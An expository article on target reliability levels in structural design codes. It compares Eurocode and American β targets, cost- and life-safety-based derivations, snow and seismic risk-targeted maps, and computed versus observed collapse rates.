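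The Eurocodes recommend a β of 3.8 over fifty years for ordinary buildings, 3.3 where failure would have minor consequences and 4.3 where it would be especially serious. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, dates the first targets in codes to after 1985, following about fifteen years of research. He lists a 1981 German study by König and Hosser that already gave both 3.8 and its one-year equivalent, 4.7. He says the considerations behind such targets include economics, human safety, the environment and calibration to previous codes. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe a continuing discussion about target levels for the second generation of Eurocodes.

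The American building targets cover fifty years, while the bridge target covers seventy-five. The next table converts them to a common period, assuming that the chance of failure is the same every year and that years are independent.

| Target | β as stated | Chance of failure per year | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American buildings, dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 over 50 years | 1 in 37,000 | 3.0 |
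| American buildings, with wind | 2.5 over 50 years | 1 in 8,000 | 2.5 |
| American buildings, with earthquake | 1.75 over 50 years | 1 in 1,200 | 1.75 |
| American bridge girders | 3.5 over 75 years | 1 in 320,000 | 3.6 |
| Eurocodes, ordinary buildings | 3.8 over 50 years | 1 in 690,000 | 3.8 |

The Eurocode target allows almost twenty times fewer failures than the American target for gravity loads. But the two groups of code writers used different statistics and strength formulas, so European buildings are not necessarily twenty times safer. Köhler points out that many of those formulas contain conservative simplifications, or "hidden safety", which are hard to measure and differ from one formula to the next.

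The assumption that years are independent is also doubtful. Snow and wind vary from year to year, but a beam that is weaker than its specification is weak every year. Surviving its first winters is some evidence that a building is strong, so its chance of failing over fifty years is less than fifty times its chance of failing in the first. *The target reliability of the eurocodes* describes the resulting confusion. The Eurocodes give targets of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for fifty but don't specify which period engineers should use, and some one-year calculations use 4.45 or 4.2 instead of 4.7. A target of 4.2 allows ten times the annual chance of failure that 4.7 does. Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, describe similar inconsistencies across national and international codes and recommend annual targets.

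The American load standard of 2010 does give its target failure probabilities per year. According to the National Academies, the targets for everything except earthquakes run from 3 in 100,000 for failures with mild effects to 7 in 10 million for sudden failures that cause widespread collapse. The first figure is nearly the same as the 1 in 37,000 that the 1980 study implies.

Engineers accept much lower reliability targets for existing structures. Mertz gives a β of 2.5, a failure probability of about 6 in 1,000, for one of the levels at which American engineers rate existing bridges. Nowak and Kaszyńska, in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures*, recommend subtracting 1.0 from the β of a new design. For a girder that shares its load with others, that lowers β over fifty years from 3.5 to 2.5, which makes failure about 27 times as likely. Strengthening an old bridge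 costs far more than adding steel to a new design, and inspections reduce the uncertainty about the old bridge's condition. But nobody could replace a historic building, so Nowak and Kaszyńska set targets for historic buildings at least as high as for new structures.

Their targets for short periods show that β can be misleading on its own. If engineers assess the same girder for only the next five years, the recommended β for an existing structure is 2.0, which means a failure probability of 1 in 44 over those five years. That is about 1 in 220 per year, compared with 1 in 320,000 per year for a new girder under the bridge code.

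### Targets from the cost of failure

Extra strength costs money, and each addition reduces the risk by less than the one before. At some point, more strength costs more than the losses it prevents. Vrouwenvelder gives a simple formula for finding this point. The total cost C of a structure over n years is

C = C₀ + C₁X + nC_fP

C₀ is the part of the construction cost that doesn't depend on strength, X is the amount of strength, C₁ is the price of each unit of strength, C_f is the cost of a failure and P is its probability per year. Vrouwenvelder assumes that P falls exponentially as strength increases, so that P = exp(−X/a). Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the cheapest failure probability:

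P = aC₁ / (nC_f)

The product aC₁ is the price of enough extra strength to divide the failure probability by about 2.7.

Suppose that an office building costs $1 million and will stand for fifty years. A collapse would cost $4 million, including rebuilding, and each $2,000 of added strength divides the annual failure probability by 2.7. The best failure probability is then

2,000 / (50 × 4,000,000) = 1 in 100,000 per year

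which is an annual β of about 4.3. At this level, the expected loss from collapse over the building's life is $2,000. If the owner spent another $2,000 on strength, the expected loss would fall to about $740, which saves only $1,260. If the owner spent $2,000 less, it would rise to about $5,440. Both changes leave the owner worse off.

The example also shows why existing structures have lower reliability targets. If strengthening the finished building costs ten times as much, the best failure probability rises to 1 in 10,000 per year. If the building also has only ten years left, the best probability rises to 1 in 2,000 per year. *Risk based derivation of target reliability levels for life extension* uses similar reasoning for wind turbines near the end of their planned lives and arrives at an annual β of about 3.1, or a failure probability of roughly 1 in 1,000.

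The formula ignores interest, although a dollar lost in forty years matters less to an investor than a dollar spent today. Köhler's fuller version replaces n, the number of years, with 1/(γ + ω), where γ is the interest rate and ω is the yearly chance that the owner replaces the building for other reasons. (This γ is unrelated to the load factors.) With an interest rate of 3% and an expected life of fifty years, 1/(0.03 + 0.02) is only 20, and the best failure probability for the office building rises to 1 in 40,000 per year.

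The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, used cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures to produce the table in JCSS's *Target Reliability*. All its values are for one year:

| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β = 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | β = 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
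| Normal | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | β = 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

The JCSS rounded the probabilities. It classifies consequences by the ratio of construction cost plus direct failure cost to construction cost. Consequences are minor if the ratio is below 2, as for a farm building or a mast. Offices and blocks of flats usually have ratios between 2 and 5, and hospitals, theatres and main bridges between 5 and 10. If the ratio is above 10 and the losses are also very large in absolute terms, the JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

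The committee considers 4.2 the value for the most common case. This corresponds to a β of about 3.2 over fifty years, close to the 3.0 that the American study found in existing buildings and well below the Eurocodes' 3.8.

The table also gives a reason for the low American earthquake target. When a load or strength has a coefficient of variation above 0.40, as earthquake loads do, the JCSS advises choosing a lower target because a high one would be too expensive to reach. For moderate consequences and expensive safety measures, the table allows 1 failure in 2,000 per year. The American team's target of 1.75, carried over from old practice, amounts to 1 in 1,200 per year.

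Like other calculated values of β, these targets leave out human error. Köhler argues that this need not distort the choice of strength, because the optimum depends on how quickly the failure probability falls as strength increases. Errors that are just as likely to bring down a slightly stronger building don't change that rate, so they don't change the optimum.

A more serious weakness is the quality of the inputs. The table does not precisely define "large" or "small" costs of safety, and Köhler writes that this leaves any choice of row open to dispute. The cost of a failure is also hard to estimate. One method he describes is to infer it from existing codes, assuming they are optimal on average. Past practice then determines one of the main inputs to a target that appears independent of it.

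### Targets from risk to life

A cost calculation has no obvious place for deaths, so some engineers have set limits on risk to life directly. The British construction research association CIRIA published an early formula in *Rationalisation of Safety and Serviceability Factors in Structural Codes* (1977). The permitted probability of failure over a structure's life is

P = 10⁻⁴ × K × T / n

where T is the design life in years, n is the average number of people in or near the structure, and K is a social factor. K is 0.05 for homes and offices, 0.5 for bridges and 0.005 for dams and places of public assembly. An office with 100 people and a life of fifty years may have a failure probability of 1 in 400,000, or a β of about 4.6. CIRIA's review mattered in practice: according to *Assessment of the Reliability of Concrete Bridges*, engineers used its calibration method to derive the partial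 factors in the British code for steel bridges.

The Canadian engineer D. E. Allen proposed a different formula in 1981:

P = 10⁻⁵ × A × T / (W√n)

A depends on the activity and is 1 for ordinary buildings. W depends on how much warning people would have. It is 1 for a sudden failure and 0.1 for a gradual one that people would notice. For the same office, Allen's formula permits a failure probability of 1 in 20,000 for a sudden failure and 1 in 2,000 for a gradual one.

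The two formulas therefore differ by a factor of 20 for a sudden failure in this office. CIRIA divides by the number of people, n, so doubling n halves the permitted probability, whereas Allen divides by the square root of n, which lets the expected number of deaths rise as buildings become more crowded. Both formulas start from a chosen constant, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

A limit can also apply to the risk each person faces. Vrouwenvelder multiplies the annual probability of failure by the chance that a given person dies if the structure fails, and requires the result to stay below 1 in 100,000 times an adjustment factor. If a collapse would kill one occupant in ten and the factor is 1, the annual probability of failure must stay below 1 in 10,000. The factor depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much safety costs. Engineers set it by comparison with risks people accept elsewhere, such as car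 travel, which by his figures kills about 1 person in 13,000 per year.

The life quality index bases the limit on what a society can afford. Economists use it to estimate how much a country can spend to prevent one more death, given its national income, its life expectancy and the time its people spend working. Using a 3% interest rate and adjusting for differences in prices, Köhler gives figures of $4.3 million in Australia, $2.8 million in the United States, $712,000 in Brazil and $48,000 in Mali. These figures describe what a country can pay for small reductions in everyone's risk, and he warns against reading them as the value of a person's life.

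Applying the index to the office building means replacing the cost of failure with this sum multiplied by the expected number of deaths. If a collapse would kill two people, the American figure gives a maximum failure probability of about 1 in 57,000 per year. This is stricter than the cost optimum of 1 in 40,000, so the limit on risk to life determines the design. *Economic and human safety reliability levels for existing structures* (2015) reports that this is common for older structures, because cost calculations for them tend to produce rather low levels of reliability. With the figure for Mali and the same cost of strengthening, the limit would be about 1 in 1,000. A government can use the index to decide how to spend limited money on safety, but it also gives people in poorer countries a weaker claim to protection.

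### Is a copied target more than an old judgement?

A critic can object that computing β for old designs only turns the judgement of earlier committees into a number. Mertz accepts much of this for bridges, writing that the new code made them more uniformly safe but that the level of safety is "still relatively subjective". European engineers cannot always trace the judgement. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (2022) reports that most partial factors for concrete came from expert judgement and earlier procedures, and that sound background documents are missing.

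Defenders of calibration reply that decades of use had tested the old judgement. Nowak and Kaszyńska argue that if nobody reports problems with a class of structures, the code behind it is adequate and possibly conservative. The lack of reported problems is real evidence, because thousands of buildings and bridges stood under loads the code writers could not control, and a factor that was far too low would have produced collapses.

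But this evidence does not determine a particular target. The American bridge engineers took the average β of existing designs, while Nowak and Kaszyńska suggest that code writers could take the minimum. Engineers were content with both the average of 3.5 for the bridges Mertz describes and the 1.5 of some short spans, which has nearly 300 times the failure probability. A collapse can show that a safety factor is too low, but no comparable event shows that one is too high, so an unnecessarily large factor can stay in use for decades. The National Academies acknowledge that no one knows exactly what failure rate society would accept.

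Experience supports the old designs much better than it supports the β calculated for them. That was enough for the 1980 team, which used calibration to keep the overall level of safety while reducing the differences between designs. Köhler notes that a comparison of old and new designs is fairly insensitive to errors in the assumed statistics, as long as the errors affect both alike. But the same errors make the target unreliable outside the calculation that produced it. Suppose a committee replaces a conservative strength formula with an accurate one and keeps a target β of 3.0. If the original calculation ignored the old formula's conservatism, new buildings will be weaker than the old ones, although their calculated β is the same.

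Experience also can't justify a target where there is little of it. The National Academies observe that innovation leaves engineers less time to learn by trial and error, and give wind energy as an example. The first designers of offshore wind farms had no long record of similar structures to copy a target from.

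## Do designs that follow calibrated codes reach the target on paper?

Engineers can check how close a code comes to its target by computing β for a large sample of designs that just satisfy the code. This check relies only on calculation, so it doesn't show whether real structures fail at the computed rate.

### The Eurocodes and their target of 3.8

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, computed β for 810 designs. The designs covered nine combinations of material and type of failure, from steel beams in bending to pile foundations, each under wind, snow or imposed load (the European term for people, furniture and stored goods). They also varied the permanent share of the total load. Their averages give common designs more weight, so concrete in bending counts for 40% and aluminium for less than 2%.

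Their results bear on a choice that every member country has to make. The final draft of the second-generation Eurocodes, from 2022, keeps three alternative rules for adding up loads, and each country's standards committee selects one. With G for permanent load, Q for variable load and the existing factors, the rules are

Rule A: 1.35G + 1.5Q

Rule B: the larger of 1.35G + 1.5ψQ and 1.15G + 1.5Q

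Rule C: the larger of 1.35G and 1.15G + 1.5Q

The factor ψ (psi) is 0.7 for imposed load, 0.6 for wind and 0.5 for snow.

| Rule | Average β over 50 years | Standard deviation of β | Probability of failure at the average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.74 | 0.46 | 1 in 10,900 |
| B | 3.51 | 0.39 | 1 in 4,500 |
| C | 3.48 | 0.37 | 1 in 4,000 |

Rule A comes close to the target β of 3.8, which allows 1 failure in 13,800. Rules B and C fall short of the target but make β more even across structures. They do this by requiring less strength, mainly in structures with a lot of permanent load, which tend to have the most to spare. Rule C requires 12% less strength than Rule A when 80% of the load is permanent, but only 3% less when 20% is.

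Even under Rule A, β varied widely among individual designs that complied with the code. It ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000.

This scatter makes the average probability of failure higher than the probability at the average β. If the values of β follow a bell curve around 3.74 with a standard deviation of 0.46, the average probability of failure is about 1 in 2,900, nearly five times the target probability. With the same average β and a standard deviation of 0.24, it would be about 1 in 7,200.

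Köhler and colleagues reached the lower figure of 0.24 by giving each type of load its own factor and choosing the factors by least squares. The factor for permanent load fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The single factor of 1.5 for variable loads became 1.60 for imposed load, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. They kept the strength factors fixed, and most of the remaining scatter was between materials.

The snow factor rose so much because of two of the study's assumptions. It assumes that the average fifty-year peak snow load is about 99% of the code's nominal value, compared with 90% for wind and 74% for imposed load, so the nominal value for snow contains almost no margin. It also assumes that snow has the largest scatter of the three, mostly from uncertainty about how much of the snow on the ground ends up on the roof. Under the new factors, a light roof with 80% of its load from snow would need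 44% more strength than under Rule A, while a floor with 30% of its load from people and furniture would need 6% less.

The equations in the 2022 draft still apply one factor to all variable loads, and Köhler and colleagues present their own factors as preliminary. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, also recommended different factors for imposed load, wind and snow. They studied steel structures under Central European conditions and found that the recommended factors gave a lower reliability than the Eurocodes call for. Some older national codes had already made a similar adjustment. For example, a former Hungarian standard raised its snow factor from 1.40 to 1.75 depending on the ratio of snow to permanent load.

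### One snow factor for a whole country

For about forty years, American engineers multiplied the 50-year ground snow load by a single factor of 1.6. The 50-year load is the one with a 2% chance of being exceeded at a site in any year. The factor came from the average behaviour of snow at eight sites, according to *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022). The 2022 edition of ASCE 7, the American standard for design loads, dropped the factor.

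The old rule based every design on the 50-year snow load, which is equally rare everywhere, but the risk to roofs still varied by site because loads beyond that level grow faster in some places than in others. In Duluth, Minnesota, snow accumulates through the whole winter, and an extreme winter is not very different from a normal one. Baltimore usually gets little snow, and its highest loads come from a few huge storms.

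*The 2020 National Snow Load Study*, by Bean, Maguire and colleagues, supplied the new loads and illustrates the difference with probability curves for three cities. The 100-year load is 36% higher than the 20-year load in Duluth, where the curve has a light tail, 53% higher in Rochester, New York, and 83% higher in Baltimore, where the tail is heavy.

The factor of 1.6 gave uneven protection across the same three curves. Snow would exceed the factored load about once in 24,000 years on the light-tailed curve, about once in 500 years on the middle curve, and about once in 200 years on the heavy-tailed curve.

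The effect on β is smaller, because a roof's safety also depends on the strength of its beams and on how much snow stays on it. *Reliability-Targeted Design Ground Snow Loads in ASCE 7-22* (Maguire and Bean, 2022) gives illustrative β values of about 2 for the plains and the mid-Atlantic coast, 3 for a typical location and 3.25 for the mountains. These correspond to fifty-year failure probabilities from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 1,700. Colorado contains both extremes, and when Liel, DeBock and colleagues (2017) mapped the state in *Reliability-based design snow loads*, some sites needed a design load above the 50-year value to reach a β of 3.0, while others needed one below it.

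The 2022 standard replaces the 50-year load with a load computed separately for each place. Bean and colleagues started from 236 million daily snow measurements and kept nearly 8,000 locations with long enough records. At each one they fitted a curve to the highest snow load of every winter, and then ran a simulation:

1. Choose a trial value for the ground snow load, and size a steel roof beam so that it just passes the code with a snow factor of 1.0.
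2. Draw a million random combinations of fifty-year peak snow, the share of it that reaches the roof, the roof's own weight and the beam's strength.
3. Count the combinations in which the beam fails. For an ordinary building, the limit is 1,349 in a million, which corresponds to a β of 3.0.
4. If there are more failures than that, raise the trial load and repeat.

Hospitals and other essential buildings have a β target of 3.5, or 232 failures in a million. The old code multiplied the ordinary snow load by 1.2 everywhere to get the load for these buildings. The new ratio varies by location, because reaching the higher target takes a larger increase where the tail of the snow load distribution is heavy.

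Baltimore had one of the largest changes. Its factored ground snow load went from 40 pounds per square foot (25 × 1.6) to 60, which raised the total design load on a light roof by 30%. The extra steel added just under 1% to the total cost of two metal buildings that Maguire and colleagues used as examples. Baltimore County had already required more than the new standard does, and Denver and Portland had also overridden the national loads. Local engineers had noticed the problem without computing β. The State of Oregon has since replaced its own snow map with the national one. In most of the country, the factored load on a flat roof is now between 0.95 and 1.15 times its old value, and the average increase is 5%.

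The new loads give equal reliability everywhere for only one design, a steel beam under the flat roof of a heated building, with a dead load of 15 pounds per square foot. Bean and colleagues say that other structures will still differ in reliability, so variation between kinds of roof remains.

### Earthquake maps that aim at collapse

American earthquake codes made the same change before the snow code did. Their earlier maps showed the level of shaking that had a 2% chance of being exceeded at each site in fifty years. *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) explains why designing to these maps did not make buildings equally safe. If every building collapsed when shaking reached the mapped level, and never below it, the chance of collapse would be 2% everywhere. But nobody knows the exact level at which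 a building will collapse, because it depends on the quality of construction and on details of the ground's motion that a single measure of shaking leaves out.

The newer method combines a hazard curve, which gives the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds each level, with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building collapses at each level. Luco and colleagues assumed a lognormal fragility curve with a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped level of shaking and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. On that curve, half of such buildings would collapse at about 2.8 times the mapped level.

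The yearly rate of collapse is then

λ = ∫ H(a) f_C(a) da

H(a) is the yearly rate of shaking stronger than a, and f_C(a) is the probability density of the building's capacity, the level of shaking at which it collapses. Like the integral of load and resistance for a beam, this integral adds up every way the demand can exceed the capacity. The chance of collapse in fifty years is 1 − exp(−50λ). The mapmakers adjust the design shaking, which also moves the fragility curve, until this chance is 1%. The adjusted shaking is called the risk-targeted ground motion.

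A simplified example shows why the shape of the hazard curve matters. Suppose two cities have the same mapped shaking, but shaking twice as strong is 8 times as rare in the first and only 2.8 times as rare in the second. With the fragility curve above, a building designed for the mapped shaking has a 1.65% chance of collapse over fifty years in the first city and 0.89% in the second. The risk is higher in the first city because moderate shaking is much more common there, and some buildings are weak enough to collapse in it. Bringing the risk to 1% in both cities requires raising the design shaking by 18% in the first and lowering it by 8% in the second.

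On the real maps, the design shaking fell by as much as 30% around New Madrid in the central United States, near Charleston in South Carolina and on the Oregon coast. It changed by less than 15% almost everywhere else. A 1% chance of collapse over fifty years corresponds to a β of about 2.3. That value isn't directly comparable with the 1.75 in the 1980 study, which applied to single members, not the collapse of a whole building.

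The target also doesn't apply near very active faults, mainly in California, where the code caps the design shaking at a level estimated for a large earthquake on the nearby fault. Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses*, found that capped design values can be up to 30% below the risk-targeted ones. In the first city of the example, a 30% reduction would raise the chance of collapse from 1% to about 2.9%.

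*Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) describes two proposals to phase out the caps. One would have accepted a slightly higher collapse risk across the whole country, and the other a higher risk only near the most active faults. The 2020 national recommendations adopted neither. The formula published with *Gridded risk-targeted spectral response acceleration data and 84th-percentile spectral acceleration data* shows that the 2022 standard still has a cap. People near those faults therefore live with a higher computed risk than the stated target, although no code gives a number for that higher risk.

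### Codes that fix the hazard but not the risk

Italy's seismic code still sets the design shaking by its return period, the average time between occurrences of stronger shaking. In *Seismic Reliability of Code-Conforming Italian Buildings*, Iervolino, Spillatura and Bazzurro (2018) tested how uniform the resulting safety is. The study covered five types of building: masonry, concrete cast on site, precast concrete, steel, and buildings on isolating bearings that reduce the shaking they receive. Engineers designed each type by normal practice for sites with different levels of hazard. The researchers then subjected three-dimensional computer models of the buildings to earthquake records to obtain fragility curves, and combined these with the official hazard curves.

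Reliability was generally lower at sites with higher seismic hazard, even though the design shaking had the same return period at every site. A return period fixes how often shaking exceeds the design level but not by how much, and a building's survival depends on both. Franchin, Baltzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Seismic reliability of Italian code-conforming bridges*, found the same pattern in bridges and consider it relevant beyond Italy because the Italian code is close to the Eurocode. The code still brought the largest average gain in safety of any Italian seismic code, according to Iervolino, Baraschino and Spillatura (2023), *Evolution of Seismic Reliability of Code-Conforming Italian Buildings*.

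Offshore platforms are a more extreme case. Their design codes generally have no target probability of collapse, so owners don't usually know how likely a compliant platform is to fail. Tychsen and colleagues report that a reassessment of ISO 19902, the main international standard for fixed steel platforms, found "a huge variability" between different ways of failing. A compliant platform's reliability depends on its layout, the waves at its site and where its weakest parts are. A few weak links may determine whether the platform survives, while the owner pays for extra strength in much of the remaining steel that does little to prevent a collapse. Tychsen and colleagues responded by calibrating a design method to a failure probability that the user chooses, using a new model of breaking and non-breaking waves.

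### How much depends on the assumed statistics

Calibration can make reliability fairly even across designs. If β has a standard deviation of 0.24, as with the recalibrated Eurocode factors, about 95% of designs would lie within 0.5 of the average β. Near the European target, a difference of 0.5 still changes the failure probability by a factor of about seven or eight.

The average level of β is much less certain than this spread, because an error in the assumed statistics can raise or lower β for many designs at once. Köhler and colleagues consider the spread more robust than the averages. They advise caution in interpreting the gap between 3.5 and 3.8, partly because nobody has reported more failures in the countries that use the less strict rules.

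The American snow factor shows how far a calculated β can move. In 1980, a factor of 1.6 appeared to give a β of about 3.0. According to Bean and colleagues, R. M. Bennett repeated the analysis in 1988. By then, the code had lowered the share of ground snow that designers assume on a flat roof from 0.8 to 0.7, and new field measurements had shown that the real share varied nearly twice as much as the 1980 team assumed. The recalculated β was near 2.5 with the 1980 model of ground snow and well below 2.0 with the least favourable of Bennett's own snow models. Bennett recommended a factor of 2.0, which would secure a β of only 2.0, and calculated that a β of 3.0 might require a factor as high as 4.6.

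In 2006, Galambos used the 1980 snow statistics again and found values of β consistently above 3.0. This was partly because he used the simple lognormal formula. When Bean and colleagues repeated the calculation with more exact methods, β came out slightly below 3.0. They also found that switching between two published sets of statistics for the strength of steel beams changed β by about 0.25 for the same beam, snow and code.

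The earthquake maps depend on a similar choice. Luco and colleagues found that their maps changed little overall when they varied the spread of the fragility curve from 0.6 to 1.0. The maps were more sensitive to the assumed 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking. That figure was based on computer analyses of typical buildings and on an interpretation of what the code's writers had meant by a "low likelihood of collapse". If the true figure were 20%, the chance of collapse in the first city of the example would rise from 1.65% to 4.7%. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (Liel, Luco and colleagues, 2015) adds that the standard fragility curve may be too optimistic in regions whose earthquakes differ from those used to develop it.

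Under ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, engineers should consider any failure probability together with the models used to calculate it. Nadolski and colleagues cite the standard's warning that safety factors calibrated with one set of models can give unintentionally high or low reliability when engineers use them with another.

For the snow study, Bean and colleagues also had to estimate loads far beyond their data. A β of 3.0 over fifty years means roughly one failure in 37,000 years, while the snow records cover less than 150 years and often less than 50. Two curves that fit a short record equally well can give similar 50-year loads but very different design loads. They reduced this problem by smoothing the shape of the curves across each region, so that neighbouring sites with similar climates would have similar tails.

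But they treated the fitted curves as correct and left any remaining uncertainty about them out of β, because including it could have increased the design loads drastically. It would also have raised the loads most where data were poor, even if the snow there was no more dangerous, and engineers could not have told whether a high load reflected the climate or a lack of measurements. Leaving it out kept the map usable, but the stated β of 3.0 holds only if the curves are right.

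## Do real structures fail as often as the calculations say?

Very small failure probabilities are hard to check, because a structure that should fail once in 100,000 years will almost certainly stand for decades whether or not the figure is right. Suppose that every structure in a group has the same chance p of failing each year, and that the failures are independent. If one structure standing for one year counts as a structure-year, the chance of recording no failures in n structure-years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

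(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n structure-years without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true annual failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

If a thousand buildings stand for fifty years without a collapse, the record covers 50,000 structure-years, which is only enough to show that the yearly rate is below about 1 in 17,000. It is not enough to confirm the American target for gravity loads, 1 in 37,000. Confirming the JCSS value for the most common case, 1 in 100,000, takes 300,000 structure-years without a failure, and confirming the Eurocodes' 1 in 690,000 takes about two million.

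If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, though, 300,000 structure-years will usually include a few failures. In practice, engineers have to estimate the rate by dividing the number of collapses by the number of structure-years, and small counts make that estimate unreliable too. Ten collapses in a million structure-years suggest a rate of 1 in 100,000, but the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that.

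A country with millions of buildings has enough structure-years to test the calculated failure probabilities. But those buildings follow the codes of many different decades, so they aren't all equally likely to fail. Their failures also aren't independent, because a single earthquake or storm can bring down thousands at once.

### Computed and observed rates

The Bern engineer Dirk Proske has compared computed and observed failure rates for many kinds of structure. In *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, Proske and Schmid (2022) started with an earlier worldwide compilation of building collapses and divided the number of collapses by the number of buildings to get an observed rate. They also collected computed failure probabilities from 21 publications. The median computed probability, excluding earthquakes and floods, was 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about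 1 in 94,000. The observed rate was 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about 1 in 300,000.

Proske (2019), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, had already made a similar comparison for bridges, using a meta-analysis of published collapse data. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, then brought together the medians for eight kinds of structure:

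| Structure | Computed failures per million per year | Observed collapses per million per year | Computed divided by observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining walls | 1,350 | 814 | 1.7 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.5 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.1 |
| Stadiums | 280 | 33 | 8.5 |
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.7 |
| Wind turbines | 123 | 94 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.9 |
| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

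Proske gives a ratio of 2.5 for stadiums, but the calculated and observed failure rates give 8.5. He puts the typical ratio for all structures at about 2. He attributes the difference between the two rates to quality control and to conservative assumptions like the "hidden safety" that Köhler describes.

Calculations for particular structures agree with the observed rates within a factor of two or three, which would be impressive for probabilities that the National Bureau of Standards refused to read as failure rates. Comparing the observed rates with the design targets gives mixed results. The observed rate for bridges, about 1 in 8,500 per year, is 37 times the American target for a single girder. One reason is that rivers cause most bridge collapses, for example by washing away the ground under the supports, and a stronger girder doesn't prevent that. For buildings, the comparison depends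 on the code. The observed rate is about an eighth of the American target for a member under gravity loads, but more than twice the Eurocodes' target.

### How good is the match?

The median for buildings comes from a small, very mixed set of studies. Proske and Schmid report computed probabilities from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ per year and say that the studies do not represent the building stock. The median depends heavily on the choice of studies, rising from about 1 in 94,000 to about 1 in 1,700 when they include earthquakes and other accidental loads.

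Some of the numbers also measure different things. The list includes a 1982 paper by Ellingwood and Galambos, with probabilities from 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.47 × 10⁻³. These correspond exactly to β values of 3.2 and 2.7. American studies of that time usually stated β over fifty years, so these are probably fifty-year figures in a list of yearly ones, which would make them about fifty times too high. Another entry comes from a Dutch simulation of design errors that was published with a warning against using its results as absolute probabilities.

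Computed failures also include damage short of collapse. A beam that reaches its limit state may only bend or crack, and the owner may repair it. For this reason alone, computed failures should outnumber observed collapses. If the two numbers were equal, the calculation might be too optimistic.

Leaving out earthquakes and floods removes a large share of real collapses. In Proske and Schmid's figures for 2015 to 2020, earthquakes destroyed between 30,000 and 115,000 houses a year. Out of 1.3 billion buildings worldwide, that is 7 to 27 times the observed rate from all the causes they counted. They estimate that including earthquakes and floods would multiply the observed rate by 3 to 20, to between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The upper figure seems to be a mistake, because 20 times 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ is about 7 × 10⁻⁵. With that correction, the computed median would be about 9 to 60 times the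 observed rate, a much worse match than the ratio of 3.2.

The close match for nuclear plants deserves even less weight. Proske counts 600 plants and puts the technology's age at seventy years. Even if every plant had run for all seventy years, the total would be only 42,000 plant-years, with about one failure expected at the "observed" rate of 23 per million. But reactor cores have melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three units at Fukushima. The figure must depend on a narrower definition of failure or on some extrapolation, and Proske doesn't explain which.

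Collapse rates have also fallen over time. Extrapolating from his data, Proske estimates that the rate falls by a factor of about 4 per century for tunnels, 5 for bridges and 11 for dams. He cites a survey of metal bridges in which lack of knowledge caused more than half of collapses before 1900 and almost none today, while the share from natural hazards grew from 5% to 30%. The decline has not been steady. French engineers built more than 200 cable bridges in the years after 1830, but enthusiasm for them ended in 1850, when the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed and killed over 200 people.

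The collapse rate of all existing structures is therefore weak evidence about the current code. In Switzerland, by Proske's account, engineers have designed adequately for earthquakes only since 2003, and only about 15% of the country's 2.5 million structures meet that standard. Maintenance also affects collapse rates. Italian road bridges collapse under traffic at a markedly different rate from those elsewhere in Europe, and Proske thinks the cause is probably poor maintenance rather than a different code.

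### The failures that calculations leave out

Most structural failures come from gross errors, which the calculations exclude. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (Ellingwood, 1987) attributes most failures, and most of the resulting costs, to errors in planning, design, construction and use. Ordinary variation in loads and strengths accounts for the rest.

Later surveys have similar findings. In *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) review 216 publications and report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of failures to human error. They are somewhat suspicious of these percentages, because investigators often stop once they have found someone's mistake and don't ask what made it likely, such as a rushed schedule or no budget for checking. The percentages also depend on how investigators classify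 failures. For example, a roof may collapse only if a bolt is missing and snowfall is heavy, but an investigator who finds the missing bolt will probably record an error.

Larger safety factors are a poor remedy for human error. They help when an error removes only a little strength, but they don't make mistakes rarer or smaller. If an engineer misplaces a decimal point, a beam may have a tenth of the strength it needs, and a load factor of 1.6 won't make up the difference. D. E. Allen, whom Ren and colleagues quote, called safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

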